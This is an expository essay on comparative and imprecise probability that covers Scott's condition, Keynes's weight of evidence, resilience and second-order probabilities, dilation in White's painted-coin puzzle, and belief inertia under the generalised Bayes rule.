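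No probability function agrees with the new ordering. For any function that agrees with the first three judgements, adding up the inequalities gives

p(a) + p(b) + p(c) + p(d) + p(e) > 2p(a) + 2p(c) + 2p(d).

Subtracting p(a) + p(c) + p(d) from both sides leaves p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d), the opposite of the fourth judgement. Conder and Slinko (2004) conclude that comparative probability is a broader concept than probability.

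### Scott's condition

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott stated a condition that does suffice. No probability function fits if there is a list of comparisons, at least one of them strict, in which every state appears as often on the likelier side as on the less likely side. If no such list exists, at least one function fits. In the list of four above, horses a, c and d each appear twice on each side, and b and e each appear once on each side.

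Snow uses bets to explain why a person should care about such counts. For each comparison, the person picks one of two tickets, each of which pays a dollar if its event happens. With the horses, she would pick the tickets on the four events she thinks likelier and consider this portfolio better than the four tickets she turned down. But each portfolio pays two dollars if a, c or d wins and one dollar if b or e wins. She does not lose money, whereas she would in the betting argument for exact credences, so her mistake is milder, but she is still wrong to think one portfolio better than the other.

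Snow does not conclude that every rational ordering must match a probability function. Orderings by possibility violate de Finetti's fourth axiom. If Tuesday has possibility 1 and Monday 0.5, then "Tuesday" and "Monday or Tuesday" are equally possible, although Monday is more possible than the impossible event. But when no two states are equally possible, a mechanical rule turns the ordering into one that matches a probability function, in which each state is more likely than all the less possible states combined. With five states, the probabilities 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31 would work. If each ordering can be recovered from the other, it is hard to call only one of them reasonable. In Snow's view, the case for probability rests on particular tasks, such as picking as many true propositions as possible.

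Even an ordering that matches a probability function usually matches many. If a person judges only that rain is likelier than no rain, any probability of rain above 1/2 fits her judgment. She needs more events to compare before her judgments determine a single number. Leonard Savage showed that de Finetti's approach works when the states can be divided into as many equally likely events as one likes, for instance by imagining long series of coin tosses. De Finetti knew that adding events could save his conjecture, but he did not add them. Snow suspects that doing so would have spoiled the conjecture's appeal for someone who thought probability was purely personal.

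### Dropping completeness

Keynes rejected the first axiom, that a person can compare any two events, with his example of the barometer and the black clouds. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, study orderings without assuming this axiom. They identify the conditions under which a set of probability functions represents the ordering, meaning that one event is at least as likely as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a probability.

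Ana's opinions about the football match fit this pattern. She judged a win at least as probable as a draw, and a draw at least as probable as a loss. Every function in her credal set makes "win or loss" at least as probable as a draw, so she must accept that comparison too. She leaves "win" and "draw or loss" unranked because one function makes a win certain and another gives it a probability of only 1/3.

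A key axiom in Alon and Lehrer's result is a cancellation condition similar to Scott's. It requires an incomplete ordering to avoid contradictions and to include any comparison that follows from the others. Someone who makes the first three judgements about the horses must therefore also judge "b or e" likelier than "a, c or d", since every probability function that fits those judgements ranks them that way.

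### What the missing arithmetic costs

To choose between two bets with the same prize, it is enough to know which event is likelier, but most decisions involve unequal stakes. Suppose insurance costs 1 and would repay a loss of 100 from a fire, so that buying it raises expected value if the probability of a fire is above 0.01. If a homeowner judges only that a fire is less likely than no fire, her judgment is consistent with any probability below 1/2 and doesn't settle whether she should buy. She would need a further comparison, such as that a fire is likelier than drawing the one marked ticket from a box of a hundred. Enough comparisons can give useful bounds, and Ana's two implied that the probability of a win was at least 1/3.

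Ranks do not help the homeowner either. If "there will be a fire" has rank 3, converting ranks to probabilities by powers of a half gives 0.125, and she should buy, whereas powers of a tenth give 0.001, and she should not. Nothing in ranking theory favours one base over the other. Huber mentions a qualitative decision theory for ranks by Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy, but it cannot supply a probability that the ranks do not determine.

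The minimum rule also prevents small doubts from adding up. If a machine has a hundred parts and the failure of each has rank 3, then "some part fails" still has rank 3, so the owner believes the machine will work. If each part instead has an independent 1% chance of failing, the machine has about a 63% chance of failing.

Possibility measures do better on expected value if we read the numbers as upper probabilities. In the parcel example, suppose a gamble gains 10 if the parcel comes on Tuesday and loses 10 otherwise. Its lowest expected value comes from assuming the worst day in each of the nested sets, which gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Its highest is 10, since every set contains Tuesday. But at least one of any event and its negation has possibility 1, so an event's probability interval always extends down to 0 or up to 1. A possibility measure therefore cannot represent the knowledge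 that a coin is fair.

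## What evidence can warrant: weight, resilience, second-order probabilities and imprecise credences

People who think rationality sometimes requires imprecise credences base their case on the evidence a person has, and the oldest idea they use is Keynes's notion of weight. Keynes held that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but increases its weight either way, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". The gambler gives heads a probability of 1/2 on both her coins, but she has a substantial basis for that probability with the coin she has tossed a thousand times, and almost none with the workshop coin.

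Karl Popper argued that the weight of evidence is a problem for anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of rational belief. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) he imagined a penny about which we know nothing, so that the probability of heads on some future toss is 1/2. We then receive the results of an enormous number of tosses, and they fit the hypothesis that the penny is fair as well as any results could. The probability of heads on that future toss is still 1/2. If this number is our degree of rational belief, the results were irrelevant to it, even though we now know far more about the penny. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence. One response is to stop representing the belief by a single number. Another is to keep precise credences and look for the weight of the evidence in credences other than the one about that toss.

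### Matching belief to evidence

The philosophers James Joyce and Scott Sturgeon take the first course. Sturgeon holds that sharp evidence warrants a sharp attitude, while fuzzy evidence warrants at best a fuzzy one. Joyce adds that someone who adopts precise credences in ignorance ends up with absurdly definite opinions. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and spreads her probability evenly over all its possible biases. Every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, then has a probability of 1/101, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. This is 1/606 higher than the 1/6 probability that a fair die lands on one. She must therefore think it a mistake to bet $100 on the die landing on one when she could bet it on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that anyone's evidence could justify this.

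Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), uses three cases to illustrate what sort of evidence is fuzzy. If 83% of several thousand tosses of a biased coin landed heads, with no pattern, we should be about 83% confident of heads next time. We know next to nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but we should clearly be about 50% confident that it was. Suppose, however, that a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. We have no statistics about such people and no symmetry to rely on. Elga thinks it natural to give a range, such as 10% to 80%, for our confidence that the next object will be toothpaste, although he later argues against imprecise credences because of the bets they permit.

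The births example shows that scarce evidence alone does not make a precise credence unreasonable. The evidence must also leave open which value is right. Defenders of imprecision disagree about how often evidence does this. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, finds that most of them count evidence as imprecise unless it fixes an objective chance, a standard that would make nearly all evidence outside games of chance imprecise. Others have in mind evidence that is very incomplete or strongly conflicting, as when both sides in a trial have a strong case.

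The matching principle has little support beyond its plausibility. Lyon (2015) adopts it in *Vague Credence* but says he knows of no arguments for or against it. Defenders of imprecise credences need only the weaker claim that some evidence warrants an imprecise credence, but that claim needs an argument too.

### Suspending judgement

One argument for imprecise credences is that people with little evidence should be able to suspend judgement. Walley thought that even clever reasoning could not be expected to find a most probable hypothesis or a uniquely reasonable action from almost no information. Someone with a precise credence must still be ready to bet. If her credence that the next object is toothpaste is 0.5, she should gladly pay 0.45 for a bet that returns 1 if it is, and the same for a bet that returns 1 if it isn't. If her credal set instead runs from 0.1 to 0.8, she can turn down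 both bets, because she is committed to paying only up to 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

The remaining 0.7 measures her ignorance, as it would in Dempster–Shafer theory. For a single probability function, this remainder is always zero. The philosopher Franz Huber, writing about belief functions, concluded that precise Bayesians must hold that evidence never leaves any part of a question open.

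Precise Bayesians can reply that a credence of 1/2 is suspension of judgement. More generally, they may recommend the distribution with the greatest entropy, the most evenly spread one that fits the evidence. But what counts as even depends on how we list the possibilities. An even spread gives toothpaste 1/2 if the next object is either toothpaste or something else, but 1/3 if the list is toothpaste, an animal or anything else. Jon Williamson, who defends the method, argues that our choice of language for describing the problem already encodes some of our evidence. But it is hard to see what evidence about the stranger's bag would select one of these lists.

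A bolder reply goes back to William James, who held that people may believe what they like as long as it is consistent with their evidence. On that view nobody ever has to suspend judgement, so precise probabilities are not defective for leaving no room to do so. The drawback is that someone who is 99% sure the next object will be toothpaste has made no mistake.

### An even spread over what?

The philosopher Jake Chandler developed the point about lists into an argument against every precise probability function. He started from two requirements. Someone who suspends judgement about the value of a quantity should treat equally long ranges of values alike. She should also suspend judgement about any other quantity that describes the same thing.

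Suppose all we know is that a car took between one and two hours to cover 60 kilometres. If we treat equal ranges of time alike, the probability that the journey took less than 80 minutes is 1/3. The car's average speed was between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour, and the journey took less than 80 minutes if that speed was above 45. If we treat equal ranges of speed alike, the same event has a probability of 1/2. No single probability function can treat equal ranges of both time and speed alike, but the set of all probability functions can, because it gives the event the whole interval from 0 to 1 however we describe it. In climate modelling, the time that ice stays in clouds and the rate at which it falls are a similar pair of quantities.

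The unknown coin raises the same difficulty. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) recalls Rudolf Carnap's observation about two ways of assigning probabilities to sequences of tosses, both of which look impartial. If we give each of the four possible results of two tosses a probability of 1/4, seeing heads first leaves the probability of heads on the second toss at 1/2, and if we treat longer sequences the same way, we never learn anything about the coin. If we instead give equal probabilities to getting no heads, one head or two heads, a first head raises the probability of a second to 2/3.

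These arguments apply to people who want to derive probabilities from ignorance, which a subjective Bayesian is not trying to do. She can find a fast journey somewhat less likely than a slow one without showing that either duration or speed is the neutral way to describe the journey. She then has to accept that the opinion is her own rather than one the evidence supports. Defenders of imprecision also face a problem, because belief inertia may prevent someone with a set of probabilities as wide as the one that satisfies Chandler from learning anything.

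### Undecided or indifferent

Kaplan argues from preferences that being indifferent between two options differs from being undecided, because only the indifferent person has judged them equally good. Both people will end up taking one of the options, but a slightly larger prize can tell them apart, as with the bets on the election and the coin. It settles the choice for the indifferent person and may not for the undecided one. A credal set can represent this indecision. Suppose someone's probability for rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, and she can bet on rain or on a fair coin for the same prize. Raising the coin's prize by 1% makes that bet worth 0.505 of the original prize, which is still inside her range for the bet on rain, so she remains undecided.

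This shows that indecision is coherent and differs from having a credence of 1/2 in rain, but not that the evidence ever requires indecision. To argue that it does, Kaplan relied on his claim about giving evidence its due.

### Events that have no chance

It may be impossible, even in principle, to assign a precise probability to some propositions. In *Non-measurability, imprecise credences, and imprecise chances*, Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne (2022) argue that the alternative to an imprecise probability in such cases is no probability at all, which is much worse.

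Their argument starts from the fact that, given standard mathematical assumptions, a circle can be divided into an infinite sequence of pieces that are all rotated copies of one another. If a fair pointer stops at a random place on the circle, each piece should have the same chance of containing it. But if that chance is zero, the chances of all the pieces add up to zero, and if it is more than zero, they add up to infinity. Neither total is 1, so the pieces, which mathematicians call non-measurable, have no numerical chance. Still, a piece's chance should be no smaller than that of any ordinary region inside it, and no larger than that of any ordinary region that contains it. For the worst-behaved sets, these limits are 0 and 1. If our credences should match the chances we know, we should have a vacuous credence that the pointer will stop in such a set.

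Dorr, in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, objects with a case about learning. Two spinners each have a lamp that comes on when the pointer stops at certain points. On the ordinary spinner, these points make up a third of the circle. On the strange one, they form a maximally non-measurable set. Someone receives one of the spinners, chosen by a fair coin, and spins it thirty times. The lamp comes on ten times, the number expected from the ordinary spinner. Dorr thinks she should now be more confident that she has the ordinary one.

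If her credences match the imprecise chances, some functions in her credal set make exactly this series of results certain on the strange spinner, and others make it impossible. On the ordinary spinner, the series has a probability of about five in a billion. Her credence that she has the ordinary spinner, which was exactly 1/2, now ranges from about five in a billion to 1. Dorr concludes that it is not even permissible to match one's credences to imprecise chances in this way. A defender who insists that the results are no evidence, since the strange lamp might have produced them too, would have to say the same after a million spins with the lamp on a third of the time.

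Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that in a bounded three-dimensional space the proposal also conflicts with the combination of two of de Finetti's axioms for comparisons: transitivity, and the rule that adding the same disjoint event to both sides of a comparison does not change it. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, note that the original argument assumes that regions differing only by a rotation are equally likely to contain the chosen point.

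Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to sets that nobody expects to meet in practice. A less exotic source of imprecise chances would be a physical process whose frequencies never settle but stay within certain limits. Fenton-Glynn, in *Imprecise Chance and Chance-Credence Coordination*, proposes that anyone who knows that a chance is imprecise should have a matching imprecise credence. This principle doesn't resolve Elga's case of the stranger, where we know too little to say what the chances are, even imprecisely.

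### Resilience

Precise Bayesians can answer Popper as they do in the case of the gambler's two coins, by saying that the difference lies in how her credences respond to new tosses. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a credence resilient if new evidence changes it little.

A simple illustration uses beta distributions, which assign probabilities to the possible biases of a coin. Beta(1,1) spreads probability evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. Beta(50,50) concentrates it around 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 instead of 0.29. Under Beta(a,b), the probability that the next toss lands heads is a/(a + b). After h heads in n tosses it becomes (a + h)/(a + b + n), so a and b act like counts of heads and tails from earlier tosses.

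| Evidence | Probability of heads next, from Beta(50,50) | Probability of heads next, from Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| one head in one toss | 0.505 | 0.667 |
| ten heads in ten tosses | 0.545 | 0.917 |
| 80 heads in 100 tosses | 0.65 | 0.794 |

The two beliefs also assign different probabilities to sequences of more than one toss, even before any new evidence arrives. The probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 under Beta(1,1) and 1/2 × 51/101, or about 0.252, under Beta(50,50). Popper's million tosses were therefore relevant. They left the probability of one head at 1/2 but lowered the probability of two heads from 1/3 to almost exactly 1/4.

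Resilience is not quite the same as weight, though. A credence of 1/2 that the number of births in 1984 was even is extremely resilient, even though there is almost no evidence behind it. Hospital records from a hundred cities would not change it, because only a complete count is relevant.

### Second-order probability and the smooth model

A beta distribution is an example of second-order probability, which is a probability assigned to hypotheses about the probability of something. The hypotheses can be about an objective chance, such as a coin's bias, or about which credence the evidence supports. Second-order probability seems to let a person be precise while acknowledging that she is unsure of the odds.

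For a single bet, however, someone who maximises expected value needs only the average of the first-order probabilities, weighted by the second-order ones. Suppose she thinks an urn is equally likely to contain only red balls or only black balls. Her probability of drawing a red ball is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, so she is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet at the same stakes on a fair coin landing heads. The spread of the hypotheses matters only when she can bet on several draws or learn something between bets. If she puts the ball back and draws again, the probability of two reds is 1/2, against 1/4 for two heads with the coin.

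In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji changed the rule for choosing, so that the spread matters for a single bet too. For each hypothesis, one first calculates the option's expected utility. Then one applies an increasing function, φ, to each of these results, and only afterwards takes the average, using the second-order probabilities:

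value = the sum, over all hypotheses, of (probability of the hypothesis) × φ(expected utility if it is true)

If φ is linear, the ranking of options is the same as under expected utility. If φ is concave, high expected utilities under some hypotheses do not fully make up for low ones under others, so the person avoids ambiguity.

Let φ be the square root, and let a bet on red pay 1. The bet's expected utility is 1 if the urn is all red and 0 if it is all black. The square roots are also 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. A known chance of 0.25 has the same value, since √0.25 = 0.5, so the bet on red is worth as much to her as a known chance of one in four. The bet on black is worth the same, although the two bets together are certain to pay 1. With the same φ and an even spread over the possible mixtures, the model also reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. The bet on blue is worth a known chance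 of 0.296, against 1/3 for red, and the bet on "not blue" is worth 0.652, against 2/3 for "not red".

So a person can have precise credences at both levels and still prefer known odds. But she is no longer maximising expected utility, and the rule can look odd when the hypotheses have known chances. If a fair coin decided whether to fill the urn with red or black balls, the chance of red is 1/2, and it is hard to see why she should value that chance at 0.25 just because it came about in two stages. She can avoid this by applying φ only where the second-order probabilities are her own opinions. The model also requires a greater number of exact inputs than the standard theory, since she needs a probability for every hypothesis and a particular φ.

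### What these tools answer

A single probability function can distinguish a well-tested coin from an unknown one through resilience and second-order probabilities, so the argument from weight does not refute precise Bayesians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resilience by itself cannot justify preferring to bet on the well-tested coin. A decision rule that rewards resilience, such as the smooth model, could justify that preference, but it would depart from the standard theory as much as imprecise probabilities do.

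Second-order probabilities do not help with Chandler's argument, because an even spread over a coin's bias is not an even spread over the square of its bias, and someone who assigns second-order probabilities has to choose between them. They also do not allow her to suspend judgement in Walley's sense, because under expected utility they average out to one number, and she should buy the bet at any price below it. The smooth model does produce a gap between the prices at which she will buy and sell, as with the urn, where she pays at most 0.25 for either bet. But it ranks every pair of options, so a slight improvement to one of two tied options breaks the tie, and the model does not fit Kaplan's undecided person. In the non-measurable case, there are no first-order chances for second-order probabilities to average.

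Joyce's example of fewer than 17 heads is different because the figure of 17/101 already comes from a second-order distribution over the coin's bias. Adding further second-order probabilities over the bias therefore cannot make the figure less specific. To answer Joyce, a precise Bayesian needs to be uncertain about something other than the coin.

### Is a range any less arbitrary?

Carr offers such an answer, and begins by objecting to imprecise credences. She argues that if the evidence about the stranger's bag is too murky to support a credence of 0.5 over one of 0.51, it is also too murky to support the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001. Defenders of imprecision can reply that both intervals are permissible, but a precise Bayesian can say the same about 0.5 and 0.51, so this reply doesn't show that imprecision is better. Defenders of imprecision can also reply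 that the credence should be vacuous unless we know the chances. But then we would have vacuous credences about almost everything, and Carr thinks it obvious that people can be more confident of some things than of others without knowing any chances.

Or they can say that the edges of the range are vague. The natural way to model this is to give each probability a weight, with smaller weights towards the edges. Carr argues that if the weights reflect how well each probability fits the evidence, they are the person's credences about which credence her evidence supports. A credal set with weights is then a second-order probability, and the position is no longer imprecise.

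Carr herself holds that when evidence is murky, we should be uncertain about what it is rational to believe, but we can still have a precise credence about toothpaste. If someone is asked whether her evidence about the coin justifies a credence of 17/101, she can answer that she doesn't know. She bets by her actual credence, though she may be unable to tell whether the bet was rational. Carr declines to say which credence about toothpaste is right, because she thinks we should withhold judgement on that.

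Lyon accepts part of the attack. He compares credences to clouds, which have no exact boundary, and treats both credal sets and single probability functions as imperfect models of them. On this view, the sharp edges of an interval are features of the model, and so is the exactness of 0.5. This is a sensible way to treat the edges, but a precise Bayesian can adopt it too, so it gives neither side an advantage on arbitrariness. Walley's point does separate them. Carr's toothpaste gambler should pay 0.45 for a bet because her credence is 0.5, though she admits she cannot defend 0.5 against 0.4. Carr thinks this is ordinary uncertainty about whether one has reasoned well, whereas Walley would have thought it a reason not to bet.

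Miriam Schoenfield has also challenged the requirement. According to the encyclopedia, she argued in 2012 that evidence always supports some precise credence, but that people need not have it because they may be unable to work it out. The encyclopedia's reply is that this covers complicated evidence, such as a detective's file of conflicting clues, but does not answer the claim that some evidence would leave even an unlimited reasoner unable to work out a precise credence. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) she argued that anyone who judges credences by their accuracy must reject the requirement. That conclusion depends on how one scores imprecise credences. *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* (Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield) defends a different account of accuracy, on which a person may sometimes move from an imprecise credence to a precise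 one without new evidence, but never the other way. If that is right, the evidence permitted the imprecise credence but did not require it, since the person could give it up while the evidence stayed the same.

### Why the width of an interval does not measure weight

Walley tentatively suggested that the gap between the upper and lower probability might measure the weight of evidence. This can work for a long series of coin tosses, because a credal set that responds to the evidence will narrow as the tosses accumulate. But suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined a coin, and one reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. A wide interval is still reasonable, even though we have more evidence than before they spoke.

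In Lyon's example, an urn holds 100 balls, 30 of them black and the rest red or blue, so our credence that a ball drawn at random is blue runs from 0 to 0.7. A friend we usually trust says that there are between 30 and 60 blue balls, and the interval shrinks to 0.3 to 0.6. Then a friend we trust even more convinces us that the first was lying, and the interval goes back to about 0 to 0.7. We know more than we did at the start, so the weight of our evidence, in Keynes's sense, has increased, but the interval is about as wide as before. In Elga's births example, we have almost no evidence, yet the interval has no width. Lyon therefore follows Joyce in saying that width measures the specificity of the evidence, which is distinct from its weight.

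Resilience fails the same test. Suppose before the witnesses spoke we spread our probability evenly over the coin's possible biases, so that one head would have raised the probability of another to 0.667. Their testimony convinces us that the coin lands on one side nine times in ten, but we cannot tell which side. One head would now raise the probability of another to 0.82, so the testimony has given us more evidence but made our credence less resilient.

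When all the evidence consists of tosses, we can measure weight by counting them, as the sum a + b does in a beta distribution. Witnesses, factory records and physical theories have no common unit, so it is unclear what to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although sympathetic to imprecise probabilities, says that nobody has yet adequately explained whether and how they represent weight better than precise ones.

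## Learning: how a set of probabilities is revised, and why it can widen or stay put

A credal set that represents weak evidence well should also improve as better evidence comes in. The standard way to revise the set is to condition each member on the new evidence, leaving out any member that gave that evidence a probability of zero. Walley called this the generalised Bayes rule. On his account, once a person has learned E, she should pay the same for a bet on H as she would have paid earlier for one that refunded her stake if E turned out false.

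The gambler's workshop coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, and her credence that it favours heads runs from 0.2 to 0.8. A head is three times as probable if the coin favours heads as it is if the coin favours tails, so each head multiplies the odds by three in every member of her set. After one head the interval is 0.43 to 0.92, and after four in a row it is 0.95 to 0.997. Here the interval moves up and narrows, but under the same rule evidence can also widen an interval or leave it unchanged.

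### The three prisoners again

In the three prisoners problem, let q be the probability that the jailer names the second prisoner as innocent when the first is guilty and the jailer could name either of the others. If the third prisoner is guilty, the jailer has to name the second. The prisoners are equally likely to be guilty, so the probability that the jailer names the second is q/3 + 1/3, and the probability that he does so and the first is guilty is q/3. Dividing q/3 by q/3 + 1/3 gives q/(1 + q) as the first prisoner's new probability of guilt.

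If the jailer chooses by tossing a fair coin, q is 1/2 and the answer is 1/3, the same as before he spoke. But nobody knows how he chooses, so q could be anything from 0 to 1, and the generalised Bayes rule gives the interval from 0 to 1/2.

Dempster's rule gives the first prisoner a probability of exactly 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. Belief functions leave the first prisoner's 1/3 undivided between the two names, so when the jailer names the second prisoner, the rule removes only that prisoner's 1/3 and rescales the remaining two thirds. The answer of 1/2 is correct if the jailer always names the second prisoner when he can. After he names the third, it is correct only if he always prefers to name the third, so the rule can't be correct for both names with the same jailer.

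The generalised Bayes rule avoids that mistake but also gives a strange result. The calculation is the same for either name, so the prisoner knows in advance that his credence will widen from exactly 1/3 to the interval from 0 to 1/2. This is an example of dilation, in which conditioning widens a probability interval whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### A painted coin

Philosophers began debating dilation after Roger White published a puzzle about a coin in 2010. Suppose Lena has little idea whether a proposition X is true, and her credence in it runs from 0.2 to 0.9. A friend who knows the answer writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He paints the coin so that she cannot tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with "X" facing up.

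Let H be the proposition that the coin landed heads, and Y the proposition that "X" is facing up. If X is true, "X" is on the heads side, and if X is false, it is on the tails side. So Y is true exactly when H and X are both true or both false. Since the toss does not depend on X,

p(H and Y) = p(H and X) = 1/2 × p(X)

p(Y) = 1/2 × p(X) + 1/2 × (1 − p(X)) = 1/2

Dividing the first by the second gives p(H given Y) = p(X). In the same way, p(H given not-Y) = 1 − p(X).

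| Probability of X | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "X" is up | Heads, if "not X" is up | p(H and Y) / (p(H) × p(Y)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Lena's credence in heads is exactly 1/2. It widens to the interval from 0.2 to 0.9 if she sees "X", and from 0.1 to 0.8 if she sees "not X".

White thinks this is absurd. Lena hardly knows whether X is true, so seeing "X" on the coin seems to tell her nothing about which side is up, and she should stay at 1/2. But seeing "X" is irrelevant only in the middle row of the table. It would be excellent evidence for heads if she were nearly sure of X, and for tails if she were nearly sure that X was false. Staying at 1/2 would be right only if her credence in X were exactly 1/2, and defenders of imprecise credences reject that even spread.

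Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993, found that it cannot happen when a person knows the two events are independent. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, use this result to argue that White's puzzle and others like it use "independent" in more than one sense. They measure dependence by the ratio in the last column of the table, which is 1 when two events are independent, more than 1 when each makes the other more probable, and less than 1 when each makes the other less probable. The toss is independent of X, but it is not independent of which words are facing up, except under the functions that give X a probability of 1/2. Lena's set contains some functions that put the ratio above 1 and others that put it below 1, so she has not ruled out that the words are informative, and she does not know whether they would raise or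 lower the probability of heads.

Even with this explanation of why the interval widens, a critic might feel that a rational person shouldn't respond this way to words on a painted coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum traced this feeling in 2015 to the form of the evidence, "H if and only if X". People find conditioning on such statements unintuitive even when all their credences are precise. For example, someone who is exactly 90% confident of X should become 90% confident of heads on seeing "X", but few people would guess this without doing the calculation. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this explains every case of dilation. The three prisoners puzzle is a promising candidate, since it is notorious for misleading people even when they know that the jailer chooses by a fair coin.

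Dilation can look ordinary when it happens in a group of people who each have a different precise credence in X. Before the toss, they all give heads a probability of 1/2. Once they see "X", they disagree, because each now gives heads the probability she gave X. None of them has made a mistake, but the group's range of opinion about heads has widened. Levi held that one person can be torn between opinions as a group can. If he was right, her range of probabilities may widen in the same way.

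### Does dilation violate Reflection?

White's more specific objection relies on van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which holds that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she is to have them. If Lena's interval for X ran from 0.2 to 0.8, she would know before the toss that her credence in heads would become that same interval whichever words she saw. White argued that, by Reflection, her credence should already be that interval. But she knows the coin is fair, so it should be 1/2, and White concluded that imprecise credences lead to a contradiction.

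Reflection holds for each probability function in her set. The one that gives X a probability of 0.8 will give heads 0.8 if "X" comes up and 0.2 if "not X" does. Each result has a probability of 1/2, so the average is 1/2, the same as before the toss. The conflict arises only if we apply Reflection to the interval as a whole. Joyce and others reply that the interval doesn't capture everything she believes. After seeing "X" she is sure that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if it is false, and after seeing "not X" she is sure of the reverse. These are different credal sets that give heads the same interval. Before the toss she does not know which of them she will have, so there is no single future state of belief for her to adopt now.

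Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, compares two versions of Reflection for credal sets and argues that a person who is certain she will condition should follow the stronger one, Identity Reflection. Roughly, if she supposes that she will later have a particular credal set, her credences under that supposition should be the ones in that set. Lena meets this requirement, because supposing that she will have the set that comes from seeing "X" amounts to supposing that she will see "X", and conditioning on that gives the same set.

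So dilation need not violate Reflection once we state the principle for sets, but it remains awkward in practice because only the interval matters for a bet on heads alone. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides. Levi and Seidenfeld then pointed out dilation to Good, whose 1974 reply is its first published record. A cautious person who expects her interval to widen may prefer not to look, or even pay to avoid looking. Kyburg's theory rules this out by always using the most precise estimate available, but it then conflicts with conditioning. According to the encyclopedia, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think Good's result can be partly saved for imprecise credences. How much dilation should worry someone therefore depends on her decision rule.

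### Evidence that changes nothing

Belief inertia is the opposite trouble, in which an interval stays the same however much evidence comes in. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and a piece of evidence is L times as probable under the first as under the second. L is the likelihood ratio. A function that gives the first hypothesis a probability of x before the evidence gives it this probability afterwards:

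Lx / (Lx + 1 − x)

Suppose a probability function gives a hypothesis probability x, and the evidence is L times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If x is 0 or 1, updating leaves it unchanged, and as x rises from 0 to 1, the updated probability passes through every value in between. A person whose credence was vacuous, running from 0 to 1, therefore still has a vacuous credence after updating. The same is true if her credence leaves out 0 and 1 themselves. If L is 9, the function that started at 0.1 ends at 0.5, and if L is a million, one that started at about one in a million does. Her credence would change only if the evidence were impossible under the hypothesis or under its negation.

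Someone whose credence runs from 0.01 to 0.99 can learn. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 moves her interval to about 0.08 to 0.999. The interval is still very wide, but three more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength raise its lower end to 0.985.

Walley accepted inertia. He regarded vacuous credences as a trivial model of complete ignorance, itself a trivial state, and did not expect them to be useful in practice, whereas credences close to vacuous can lead to reasonable conclusions. Joyce also accepts inertia when a person knows nothing about a coin's bias. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* quotes his explanation: "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". In Joyce's view, a person can learn only if she already has some opinion about how the evidence should affect her beliefs.

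A probability function can be coherent and still respond perversely to evidence. Bradley gives an example in which the first two tosses of a coin almost certainly differ. Two heads and two tails each have a probability of 0.01, and the two mixed results each have a probability of 0.49, so heads on the first toss lowers the probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to 0.02. A person who has ruled out no probability function has not ruled out this one, and so has no view on whether one head makes another more or less likely. But after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, most people would say she ought to think the coin roughly fair, even if she started with no view.

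### Inertia without complete ignorance

Joyce mentioned, without endorsing it, a possible way out for people who do not share his view of evidence. They could require every probability function in the set to give heads on the first toss a probability within certain limits, and to give some probability to every range of possible biases, so that a person using it could in principle learn the true bias. Vallinder proves that this is not enough, because whatever tosses a person sees, her interval afterwards will still include all of her starting interval.

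His proof uses beta distributions over the coin's bias. Suppose the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin then lands heads 90 times in 100. Beta(400,480) initially gave heads a probability of about 0.45, which is within the limits, and now gives (400 + 90)/(880 + 100) = 0.5. Other members started with much smaller counts and have moved close to 0.9. The evidence has therefore widened the interval, which now runs from about 0.4 to about 0.9. After a thousand tosses, Beta(400,480) would have moved much further, but other members with larger counts would still be within the original limits. Although each function would eventually converge on the coin's true bias, the set as a whole never does.

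The person whose credence ran from 0.01 to 0.99 could learn because all the functions in her set agreed that the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9, and disagreed only about the starting probability. The functions for the coin also disagree about how much a toss should count, with no limit to how little it may count. Learning about the coin therefore requires a limit on the sum a + b. Vallinder suggests that keeping the ratio of a to b within fixed limits makes learning possible, but that restricts only the starting probability, a/(a + b), and Beta(400,480) would still qualify.

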